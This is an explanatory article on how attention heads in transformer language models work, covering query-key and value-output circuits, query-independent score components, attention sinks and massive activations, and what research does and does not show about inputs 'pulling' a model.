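# Can attention in transformers be explained mechanistically, and does it show that inputs "pull" a model?

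## What does an attention head compute, and what might "pull" mean?

Attention moves information between the words of a text inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. For each word, the network gives a weight to that word and every word before it. The weights are usually very uneven, and one word may get most of the total while hundreds of others share the rest. People who use or study these models, and sometimes the models themselves, describe this as an input "pulling" the model. This description mixes at least three claims: that a word receives a lot of weight, that it changes what the model writes, and that the model is in some way inclined towards it. The arithmetic makes these claims easier to tell apart.

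### From text to vectors

A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the language model replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

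Layers add to the vectors and do not overwrite them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream: the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added to it. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can take it apart again and work out which component supplied which piece. (Real models also rescale the stream before each block, a step that most analyses of this kind set aside.)

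The pieces can be layers, heads or features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that stands for something recognisable, such as "name of an aunt". The further the vector extends in that direction, the more active the feature. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one common way of finding features, the sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's vectors from a few entries in a very large dictionary. The rebuilding is never perfect, so an account in terms of features always leaves something out.

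### Queries, keys and values

An attention block contains several heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the residual stream. Mistral-7B, a fairly small open model, has 1,024 heads across its layers. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports, in a census of these heads, that training makes them specialise.

A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The usual gloss is that the query is what a position looks for, the key is what other positions can match it on, and the value is what it passes on if they attend to it. The gloss is handy, but nothing in the head does any looking. The whole calculation is

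softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V

where Q, K and V stack up the queries, keys and values of all positions, one per row.

The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. The dot product of query i and key j is the attention score for that pair of positions, and it is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. The head divides each score by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key, because a dot product adds up d terms and so tends to grow with d. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that without this division, large scores would push the softmax into a region where the training signal almost vanishes.

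M is the causal mask. It adds zero when the key is at or before the query's position and minus infinity when the key comes later. The model learns by predicting the next token, so the mask must hide that token from it.

Softmax then turns each query's row of scores into attention weights. It raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides by the sum over the row, so the weights add up to 1 and are all positive, except at masked positions, where they are exactly zero. A head's weights on one text make up its attention pattern. The head takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by a fourth learned matrix, the output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream.

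Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head always attends to something, even if no key matches the query well. In many heads, a large share of the weight then goes to the first token. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, which *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem. A token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times as much weight, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. So one can't tell how much attention a token with a score of 4 will get without knowing the other scores in the row.

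### Where a head attends and what it moves

Elhage and colleagues rearranged the calculation in a way that most later work has adopted. Queries and keys are used only to compute the scores, so their two matrices can be combined into one that computes each score from the residual streams at two positions. This QK circuit determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices combine in the same way into the OV circuit, which determines what the head moves from the positions it attends to.

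To show that where a head attends can be separated from what information it moves, Elhage and colleagues propose running a model twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second uses those recorded patterns instead of computing new ones from its queries and keys. In the small models they studied, which have no feed-forward networks, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. The only remaining difficulty is explaining why the QK circuit produced those patterns.

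The separation also produces a characteristic mistake. Suppose a head in a one-layer model helps to complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At "in" or "at", it attends back to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the probability of "mind" and "bay". Because the OV circuit has access only to "keep" and not to the word the head attended from, the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues report seeing such errors often. The attending position therefore affects how much weight a token gets, but not the content the head moves from that token.

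### A large weight on a small vector

A head multiplies each token's weight by its value vector, so the weight alone doesn't determine the token's contribution. For example, one query might have scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0 for four tokens, after dividing by √d. Raising e to these powers gives about 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 65.7. The tokens' value vectors, after multiplication by the output matrix, might have lengths of 0.1, 3, 1 and 1.

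| Token | Score | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.83 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| B | 2 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.34 |
| C | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| D | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

Token A receives 83 per cent of the attention and token B receives 11 per cent, but token B contributes about four times as much. Anyone who looked only at the attention pattern would misjudge which token contributes more.

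Real models do this too. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the product of weight and vector length in BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads give large weights to punctuation and to the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the boundaries between passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors at these positions are short, so their contributions are generally small. For the separator token, weight and length are negatively correlated (rank correlation −0.69). *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that in GPT-2, too, tokens that receive little attention can have much longer value vectors than tokens that receive a lot.

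The table's invented numbers exaggerate how much value vectors differ in length. Its longest vector is 30 times the length of its shortest, whereas the ratio was about 13 in the most variable of BERT's heads, and in an average head the lengths typically varied by only about a fifth around their mean. For ordinary words, then, the weight is a less misleading guide than it is in the table. The large errors come from the tokens that receive the most attention.

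Elhage and colleagues include this correction when they plot "value-weighted" attention patterns, which show how large a vector the head moves from each position. Even the corrected number measures only the head's own output. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long vector can point in a direction that no later layer uses.

### How much of a score belongs to the token?

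People who say that a word pulls attention often have something stronger in mind than a large weight. They mean that the word would get attention whatever the model was doing, because of what the word is. One can give this idea an exact meaning. Take a sample of queries and compute their average, μ. Each query is then the average plus a remainder, q = μ + r, and its score with a key k splits in two:

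q·k = μ·k + r·k

The μ·k part of the score is the same for every query and equals the key's average score over all the queries in the sample. The r·k part depends on how this query differs from the average query, and therefore on the match between the two positions.

A toy example with two-dimensional vectors shows what the split picks out. The queries are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their average is (1, 0), and there are three keys.

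| Key | Query-independent part | Match with (1, 1) | Match with (1, −1) | Score from (1, 1) | Score from (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Y = (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| Z = (1, −2) | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

For the query (1, 1), keys X and Y each get just under half of the attention, so the weights for that query don't distinguish them. When the query changes to (1, −1), X still gets about half, but Y drops to about one per cent. If "input-driven" attention has a precise meaning, it is attention like X's, which stays about the same when the query changes.

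One might expect a third kind of term, one that depends on the query alone. Such terms exist, and they have no effect. Suppose that for some query every score contains the same extra amount c. Softmax then computes

e^(s+c) / Σ e^(s′+c) = e^c · e^s / (e^c · Σ e^s′) = e^s / Σ e^s′

where s is the score of the key in question and s′ runs over the scores of all the keys. The factor e^c cancels. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, tested this on trained models. Many transformers add a fixed vector, a bias, to every key, and the dot product of a query with that vector is the same for all keys. They replaced the key biases of RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, with random numbers between −5 and 5, and its accuracy on a sentiment task stayed at 96.44 per cent to the last digit. When they did the same to the query biases, accuracy fell to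 70.07 per cent. A bias on the query side meets a different key at each position, so it does not cancel, and it forms part of μ.

Yin, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangled Non-Local Neural Networks*, derived the split in this form for image models, and they subtract the average key as well. With ν for the average key,

q·k = (q − μ)·(k − ν) + μ·k + q·ν − μ·ν

The last two terms are the same for every key, so they cancel, leaving a "pairwise" term and a "unary" one. The published equation has a plus sign before the final constant, but the constant cancels either way. Subtracting the averages, rather than any other vectors, provably makes the normalised differences between pairs as large as possible.

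They trained two image models on photographs of streets, one with only the pairwise term and the other with only the unary term. The pairwise model linked pixels within the same object or surface (an overlap of 0.635 with the true regions, against 0.259 for random attention), and the unary model picked out boundaries (0.460 against 0.135). When a model learned with both terms in the ordinary formula, the pairwise term's overlap with regions fell to 0.318 and the unary term's overlap with boundaries fell to 0.172. A score can always be split exactly into these two terms, but in a trained model each term need not have one recognisable function.

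More recent work on images suggests that the query-independent part can be large. Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, observed that in the deeper layers of image classifiers, nearly all queries attend to the same few tokens. They added to each head a learned number per token, the same for all queries, and retrained. Although nothing forced it to, this number came to approximate each key's average score, μ·k, more closely in deeper layers. The number also varied with the image and the head, so one head may favour a token for all queries while another does not.

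### Why no token attracts attention by itself

The value of μ·k depends on which queries are averaged to get μ, which is the simplest of several reasons not to treat it as the token's own power of attraction, like a mass. If the average in the toy case covers only the query (1, 1), then μ becomes (1, 1), the remainder vanishes, and the entire score of every key counts as query-independent. Key Y then appears to attract attention regardless of the query, even though it got its weight by matching one. In a real model, the average could cover one text, many texts of one type, or a broad collection, and each can give a different result. An average over all positions also includes queries that could not have attended to the token, because the causal mask prevents queries that come before a token from scoring it. Any figure for the query-independent part therefore needs a statement of which queries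 were averaged.

Position is a further difficulty because most current models use rotary position encoding. Before taking the dot product, the model divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, some pairs quickly and others slowly. *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) shows that position then affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens. The same query can therefore give different scores to two tokens whose keys are identical before rotation, because one is nearer, a case that *LLM Biases* (2026) works through. A key's score against the average query becomes a curve over distance instead of the single number μ·k.

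These curves explain much of what heads do. *TriAttention* (2026) examines queries before the rotation and finds them tightly bunched. It divides the length of the average query by the average length of the queries, which gives 1 if they all point the same way. In Qwen3-8B, an open model, about 90 per cent of heads score above 0.95, and the overall figure is nearly the same for mathematics, code and chat. The score measures how closely the queries align, not the share of attention that is independent of the query. Without rotation, the product of the average query and the average key would be the same for every pair and would cancel in the softmax. Rotation makes that product vary with distance, so it no longer cancels, and the head gives more weight to tokens a certain number of steps back.

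*TriAttention* predicts scores from the two averages and the distance alone. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.72 with the actual scores in the first head of the first layer, and a mean correlation above 0.5 over all heads in each of three models. Correlations of this size leave roughly half or more of the variation to be explained by the content of the tokens. Jonasson uses the same simplification and points out that it breaks down for keys that are far from the average, which often belong to the tokens that receive the most attention.

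The last obstacle is that the key itself can depend on context. In the first layer, a key reflects the token and perhaps its position. From the second layer on, the head computes the key from a residual stream to which earlier heads have added information from elsewhere in the text. Elhage and colleagues show this with the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. This works only because a head in an earlier layer has copied into each position some information about the preceding token, which the induction head matches against the current token. So the key at "Sally" in "Aunt Sally" contains some information about "Aunt", and the same name in another sentence would have a different key and could get a different score from the same query.

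Every step also uses learned matrices, so the same text produces a different attention pattern in a model with different weights. The defensible claim is that a given head, at a given distance and over a stated set of queries, gives higher scores to keys of a certain kind than to competing keys. "This token attracts attention" is acceptable shorthand for that, as long as nobody takes it to describe a property of the token itself.

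### Three senses of "pull"

We can now name the different claims behind "pull". In the **weight sense**, a token pulls if it receives a lot of attention. Anyone with access to the model's internals can read this exactly from the attention pattern, but a summary of the pattern should specify whether it covers one head or all of them, and one query or an average over queries. A claim that the token would get its weight regardless of the query also needs support from the split above.

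In the **influence sense**, a token pulls if it changes the output. An attention pattern cannot establish this, as the table of four tokens showed. It cannot rule out influence either, because a token can matter a great deal to an output even when the head that produces the output gives it no weight. In the induction example, a later head attends to "Sally" because an earlier head copied information from "Aunt" to that position. Showing influence requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing an input, a weight or an activation, holding everything else as fixed as possible, and observing the effect on the output.

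A substitute that takes less computation is to calculate how much the output would respond to a very small change in each input vector. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, did this for a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 85 documents, and compared the result with the attention each token received over all heads and positions. The average rank correlation was 0.534 with plain attention weights and 0.635 when they multiplied the weights by the length of what the head writes. Attention and influence are therefore clearly related in aggregate. But these figures are averages over hundreds of heads and a whole document, and with a correlation of about 0.6, the most attended token could still have little influence on a particular answer. The effect of a very small change may also differ from the effect of deleting a word.

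In the **preference sense**, a token or the thing it names pulls a model if the model is inclined towards it. Showing this requires evidence that the model chooses the same option when the experimenter changes the order, wording and surrounding text, and that it gives up something else to get it. The case would be stronger if altering an internal state shifted those choices. A large attention weight or a large influence on the output is not enough, because a model may attend heavily to the words that make it refuse a request, and those words certainly influence its output.

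The field's vocabulary makes these senses easy to confuse. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write that certain heads in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku have an "overall inclination" to attend to correct answers. They mean that the query-independent part of the score, which is fixed on the query side, favours keys with a "correct answer" feature. This is a claim about some heads in the weight sense of "pull", not a claim that the model likes correct answers or anything else. When a model states that it feels a pull, the statement might refer to any of the three senses or none of them, and the wording alone is not enough to tell which.

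### What counts as an explanation

Researchers who say they have explained attention may have explained different things. Some explain a single score. A score is linear in the query and linear in the key, so if both are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, which can be ranked by size. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) relies on the same property and also reports how much of a score its features leave unexplained. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this approach. A token's score does not account for its weight, because the weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. Explaining why a head attended to one position may therefore require explaining why it gave the others less weight.

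Others try to explain a whole head by describing what it does over a large body of text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built an interactive tool for this. The census of Mistral-7B was coarser. It sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads, over 102,400 queries from four novels, into twelve operations by where the attended token sat relative to the query. Such a description can be right about a head in general and still fail to explain why the head attended to a particular word in a particular sentence.

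Another question is why training produced a head with this pattern, or whether training was responsible at all. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) finds that GPT-2 networks already have a U-shaped position bias at initialisation, when their weights are random. At that stage, with or without rotary encoding, a head attends about evenly to the tokens the mask lets it see, and no features have formed that could match one another. Even a complete list of feature pairs would therefore not show that part of a trained model's position bias may have come from the architecture.

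## Where does attention go, and why does the first token get so much?

Most of the attention in a language model goes to a few tokens that contribute little content, and about half of the rest goes to tokens within 64 positions of the query. The most detailed count is in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (November 2026), which covers Mistral-7B on passages of 2,048 tokens. In that count, 60 per cent of the total attention went to attention sinks, the tokens that receive a large share of attention while contributing little. Sinks were defined broadly to include the marker that opens every text, the first 64 positions, newlines, and any other token that receives more than 5 per cent of a passage's attention. The 60 per cent therefore includes attention to some ordinary words near the start, and the first token alone gets less.

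The other 40 per cent divides like this:

| Where the attended token is | Share of non-sink attention (per cent) |
|---|---|
| The query's own position | 7.2 |
| One token back | 8.1 |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1 |
| 9 to 64 tokens back | 19.1 |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4 |
| Function words 65 or more tokens back | 17.3 |
| Induction and copying targets | 5.9 |
| Sentence starts, numbers, quotation marks and brackets | 5.8 |

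Distant function words, such as "the" and "of", get almost as much attention as distant content words, although they carry far less information. In the census, they count as a weaker kind of sink. Induction and copying, in which a head uses an earlier occurrence of the current token, account for 2 to 3 per cent of all attention when sinks are included.

Few heads perform only one operation. In the median head, the largest of the census's twelve operations accounts for 23 per cent of the non-sink attention. The median head also usually divides its attention between sinks and other tokens rather than switching between them, since it puts 90 per cent or more on sinks for only 3.8 per cent of queries. A quarter of heads reach that share for more than 22.6 per cent of queries.

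The sinks' share varies a lot with depth. Counting layers from 0, it is between 35 and 39 per cent in layers 0 and 13, and 84 per cent in layer 2. The split of the remaining attention barely changes. In every group of layers, nearby tokens get about half of it and distant content words get 18 or 19 per cent. Grouping attention by distance doesn't show how some heads specialise, though. The census identified the heads whose choice of an earlier occurrence best predicts the next word, and the 13 identified in both halves of its data are all in layers 15 to 22. All these figures come from one model run on fiction, and could be different for code or conversation.

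### Do different models attend to the same tokens?

In October 2026, Maiorca and colleagues tested whether different models attend to the same words in a text, which they would not do if attention depended mostly on the accidents of one model's training. The test used 850 documents and 67 open models with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters. Their measure, marginal attention, is the length-weighted attention that each token receives, averaged over all heads and queries. Models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers assigned each token's value to its characters. They also removed the average effect of position, so that models would not appear to agree merely because they all attend more to the start of a text.

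A model's ranking of the tokens had an average correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models, compared with 0.02 for the consensus on a different document. Leaving out punctuation and spaces slightly raised the agreement, so punctuation does not explain it.

Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the attention a token receives from a whole model is a property of the text. Their results support the slightly narrower claim that the ranking of tokens depends on both the text and a model that has learned to predict text of that kind. During training, a model's agreement with other models stays near zero until it predicts better than a bigram baseline, which looks only at the current token. They explain the later agreement by arguing that if two models make nearly the same predictions, and keep doing so when an input changes slightly, they must be sensitive to the same inputs. They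 prove this under assumptions about how smooth the models are, but their evidence linking sensitivity to attention comes from measurements. Mamba and RWKV-4, which are language models without attention, are most sensitive to much the same tokens that transformers attend to. Sensitivity and attention probably both reflect how useful each token is for predicting the rest of the text.

The agreement is also much weaker for how attention is divided among heads. A model divides its attention among its heads in nearly the same way on different documents (correlation 0.99), but models with different architectures divide it differently (0.37, comparing heads at similar depths). Marginal attention is an average over queries, so it can't show that a token would get attention from any particular query. A name that gets a lot of attention from a few later words could rank as high as a word that gets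 a little from every query.

### Why some positions have an advantage

Maiorca and colleagues had to remove the effect of position because causal masking gives early tokens an advantage that has nothing to do with their content. Take a text of three tokens and a model that attends evenly to everything the mask allows. In the first layer, the third token takes a third of its content from each token. In the second layer it again attends evenly, but the vectors it attends to are now mixtures. Token 1 still contains only itself, token 2 is half token 1, and token 3 is one third token 1. Repeating the averaging shows where the third token's content comes from:

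| Layers | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the first token's share approaches 1 as layers are added, even when attention is uneven and whatever the text. The proof assumes that the weights stay bounded and that every layer can give some attention to every permitted token. Restricting each token to a short window of recent tokens slows the process but doesn't stop it. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* gives the exact curve for even attention in a long text. A token a fraction x of the way through has a share proportional to (ln 1/x)^(H−1)/(H−1)!, where H is the number of layers. The curve is flat for one layer. With two layers, a token one per cent of the way in has 4.6 times the average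 share, and a token halfway through has 0.7 times the average.

Position encoding works against this advantage. Some models subtract m from each attention score for every token of distance, so attention falls off exponentially with distance within a layer. Wu and colleagues show that after t layers, the two effects together favour tokens about t/(e^m − 1) positions back. With m = 0.1, that is about 95 tokens after ten layers and 190 after twenty. Adding layers moves the peak towards the start of the text, while increasing m moves it towards the end. For rotary encoding, they analyse the simplified case in which a model uses only the slowest-rotating pair of numbers. This also favours nearby tokens, but much more weakly.

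They checked the predictions on small attention-only networks, which had to find an item in a list and report its label. Two positions held the same item with different labels, so only position could explain a difference in accuracy between them. Deeper networks favoured earlier positions more strongly, with or without position encoding. A U-shaped preference for both ends appeared only when the training data tended to put the answer first or last. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that architecture alone produces the U-shape that *Lost in the Middle at Birth* finds in untrained GPT-2 networks. However, the attention-only networks were much smaller and had no feed-forward blocks between the attention layers.

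Real transformers also have residual connections, which slow the mixing by carrying each token's own vector forward. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) includes them and finds that the collapse onto the first token is no longer inevitable. Whether it happens depends on how much mixing accumulates over the layers. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the paper's predictions of how much each position influences the output had about 85 per cent less error than calculations that ignored residual connections or gave them a fixed strength.

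*Lost in the Middle at Birth* goes further and calls this geometry the true origin of attention sinks. That seems to confuse how much of the content a token supplies with how much attention a single head gives it. In the three-token example, the first token supplies most of the content after three layers, but no head ever gives it more than an even share of attention. A sink is a very uneven share within a single head, and it develops during training. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, saw sinks appear between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps, and found none in models trained on too little data. The geometry may still help to explain where sinks form. When Gu and colleagues let tokens attend only within a moving window, the sink stayed on the first token of the whole text, as Wu and colleagues' theory would suggest, and did not move to the first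 token of each window.

### How a sink forms

Softmax pushes heads to form sinks because it makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no key matches the query. Gu and colleagues tested whether this constraint matters by training small models with different attention formulas. They count a head as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30 per cent of its attention on average, and the percentage of such heads is the model's sink rate.

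With softmax, the sink rate was 18.2 per cent. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others, removed the constraint that the weights add up to 1, and the sink rate fell to 0.4 per cent. Dividing the sigmoid weights by their sum restored the constraint, and the rate rose to 30.2 per cent. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to plain sigmoid cut the sink rate from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent and made predictions only slightly worse (a loss of 3.10 against 3.07). This is good evidence that the constraint is a cause of sinks.

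The first token becomes the sink because early layers give it a huge vector. In the census of Mistral-7B, the residual stream at the opening marker is 614 times as long as at the median token by layer 2. At the first newline it is 712 times as long, while later newlines are ordinary. Nearly all of this length comes from a few coordinates, which researchers call massive activations. They appear no later than the sink. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 the largest jump in activation comes two layers before the largest jump in attention. In Pythia it comes one layer before, and in Llama the two jumps occur in the same layer.

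An intervention shows that the massive activation contributes to the first token's large share of attention. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) changes a single coordinate of the first token's vector just before the feed-forward network that produces the massive activation in LLaMA-3.2-1B. If the coordinate is negative enough, the massive activation disappears, and the average share of attention that the first token gets in the next block falls from about 0.89 to 0.46. The drop happens abruptly as the coordinate is lowered. Part of the substantial share that remains comes from queries near the start of the text, which have few other tokens to attend to, and part may come from some other mechanism.

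Before an attention block, the model rescales the first token's residual stream. The few enormous coordinates stay large and the others shrink to almost nothing, so the head receives nearly the same vector for every text. Gu and colleagues examined the resulting key in LLaMA3-8B. It is shorter than other keys, which should lower its scores, but it points in nearly the same direction as most queries, which raises them by more. In terms of the earlier split, the first token's key has a very large query-independent part.

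The value vector at the first token is also much shorter than others, so a head that attends there adds little to the residual stream. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, show this in a head of Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply, and otherwise it attends to the opening marker. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector in the text and the marker has the shortest, so the head does almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

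The subject of the text has little effect on how much attention the first token gets. Gu and colleagues found that LLaMA3-8B's sink rate was 91.2 per cent on strings of random tokens, against 99.0 per cent on natural text. When they repeated one token throughout, the rate fell to zero. An average of identical vectors is the same vector, so every position develops the same massive activation as the first, and they all share the attention.

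Sinks can also form later in a text. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists newlines, full stops, commas and function words such as "the" and "of" among the sinks in the models it examines. Some of these are also among the distant function words that get so much attention in the Mistral census.

### Different circuits in Llama and GPT-2

How does a network find out which token is first, when rotary encoding gives it only the distances between tokens? Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, trace the answer in Llama models to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. Every later token gets an average of several vectors, and averaging vectors that point in different directions makes the result shorter. If each value vector has length 1 and any two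 have an average dot product of α², then the expected squared length of the output is

α² + (1 − α²) Σp²

where the p are the attention weights. At the first token, Σp² is 1 and the squared length is 1. A token that attends evenly to ten positions has Σp² = 0.1, so with α² = 0.5 its squared length is only 0.55.

Llama-3.1-8B shows the same trend. In its first layer, the average length of the attention output falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at position 64. The feed-forward networks of the first two blocks then amplify the difference into a very long vector with a fixed direction. This doesn't require the opening marker. When Peng and colleagues removed it, so that each text began with an ordinary word, the sink rate from the third layer on stayed at 95 per cent.

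GPT-2 uses a different signal. It adds a learned vector for each absolute position to the token's vector, and it also adds a learned bias to every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, find that the first feed-forward network turns the first position's vector into massive activations on three coordinates. The query biases line up with the keys that these coordinates produce, which raises the query-independent part of the first token's score. They tested each part on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code:

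| Change to GPT-2 | Average weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's word vector | 0.561 |
| Give the first position the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Exchange the two positions' signals as the feed-forward network transforms them | 0.035 |
| Exchange the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
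| Ignore the three massive coordinates when computing keys | 0.367 |
| Ignore three random coordinates instead | 0.563 |

In both accounts, early feed-forward networks amplify a position signal, and neither depends on the first word's meaning. They differ on where the signal comes from, and the third row of the table shows that they describe different mechanisms. Giving the first position the second position's vector doesn't change the causal mask, so the first token still attends only to itself. If GPT-2 relied on the signal that Peng and colleagues describe, its sink should survive this change, but the sink almost vanishes. Llama has no absolute position vectors or query biases, so it can't use GPT-2's circuit.

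Even models with similar architectures can differ. Removing the opening marker cuts Mistral-7B's sink rate from 87 to 2 per cent. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training with a sliding window, which often leaves the first token out of view. Barbero and colleagues' experiments suggest another possibility, that the sink depends on the marker because the marker always came first in training. Removing the marker abolished the sink in small models trained that way, while in models trained without a marker fixed in first place, the sink formed on whatever token came first.

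Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that there is no universal sink circuit, since other models form sinks without query biases, without position vectors or without feed-forward networks. A mechanism that explains attention to the first token in one model therefore needs to be tested again in other models. Sinks are also harder to prevent by removing one component, because training may produce the same pattern using others.

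### What are sinks for?

Researchers broadly agree that the first-token sink lets a head leave the residual stream almost unchanged, but they disagree about why training should favour this. Gu and colleagues give the simplest answer, which is that the head needs somewhere to put attention it can't use, and the sink acts as a bias that absorbs it. They tested this by adding to each head an extra key that belongs to no token and has a value of zero. The first token's sink rate fell from 18.2 per cent to zero, 73 per cent of heads developed a sink on the extra key instead, and the models predicted text just as well. When they gave the extra key a fixed nonzero value and made it larger, the attention moved back to the first token. So the attention goes where it changes the output least, which in an ordinary model is the first token.

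The Mistral census also supports this. Spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens makes the head draw on real content it has no use for. This harmed the model more than deleting the head, at both layers where the census reports the comparison.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help the whole network keep tokens' vectors distinct. Each attention layer mixes the vectors, and in a deep model with a long input, repeated mixing could make them too similar to tell apart. Sinks slow this down by making many heads inactive. When the researchers changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the other tokens' vectors changed much more if the opening marker had been removed. Their theory also implies that models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. In models of about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on texts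 of 128 tokens and common after training on much longer ones, although every model saw the same total amount of text.

The training experiment is better evidence, because removing the marker from a finished model may damage it in other ways. In the small models that Barbero and colleagues trained, removing a marker that had always been in first place raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so the Gemma result may partly reflect a model that no longer works properly. In Mistral, by contrast, Peng and colleagues found that removing the marker almost eliminated the first-token sink yet slightly lowered the loss, from 2.44 to 2.39. But their texts had at most 64 tokens, and according to the theory, over-mixing should occur mainly in long texts.

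The evidence from model size is mixed too. Barbero and colleagues measured the share of heads that give the first token more than 80 per cent of their attention in three Llama 3.1 models. As they had predicted, the share rose with size, from 46 per cent in the model with 8 billion parameters to 73 per cent at 70 billion and 78 per cent at 405 billion. Gu and colleagues used a threshold of 30 per cent to compare five families of models and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia.

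These two explanations are compatible, because an extra key with a value of zero absorbs spare attention, which also reduces mixing. Gu and colleagues' experiments explain why a single head benefits from a sink, and the effect of text length suggests why a network needs so many heads with sinks.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose a third role, "catch, tag, release", for sinks that appear later in a text. In one head of Phi-3 Medium, they found two sinks, with some later tokens attending to one and some to the other. Each sink's large coordinate passes to the tokens that attend to it and labels them as a group, so attention to these sinks isn't idle. The grouping is still visible in the residual stream many layers later, where other heads could use it. They also construct a two-layer network that uses such tags to average only the numbers after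 a separator.

Whether trained models use these tags is less certain. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of deleting half of a model's weights. The method that kept the sinks also kept more of the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt, and its lead grew with the number of examples. However, the methods differ in many other ways, so the loss of sinks may not have caused the loss of ability. Zhang and colleagues expect the earlier explanations to hold for the first token.

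### Models without sinks

If a sink lets a head contribute nothing, then a head with another way to do so should not need a sink, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) argues. Gated attention provides another way by multiplying each number in the head's weighted sum of values by a gate between 0 and 1. The model computes the gate from the residual stream at the query's position.

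Alibaba's Qwen team trained models with 15 billion parameters to compare several kinds of gate (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*). Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Type of gate | Attention to first token (per cent) | Largest activation, average over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate gate on each head's output | 4.8 | 94 | 5.761 |
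| Same gate for all heads | 30.1 | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gate on the values, before the weighted sum | 29.7 | 125 | 5.820 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4 | 471 | 5.917 |
| Gate that stays between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1 | 892 | 5.900 |

With a separate gate on each head, the first token's share of attention fell by nine tenths. In layer 21, where the sink had been especially strong, it fell from 83 to 4 per cent. A gate that can't close below one half improves the predictions but leaves the sink almost intact, and a gate whose value doesn't depend on the input removes only about a fifth of it. The sink evidently goes away only when heads can shut off separately and for particular queries. This fits the apostrophe head, which is useful only after an apostrophe.

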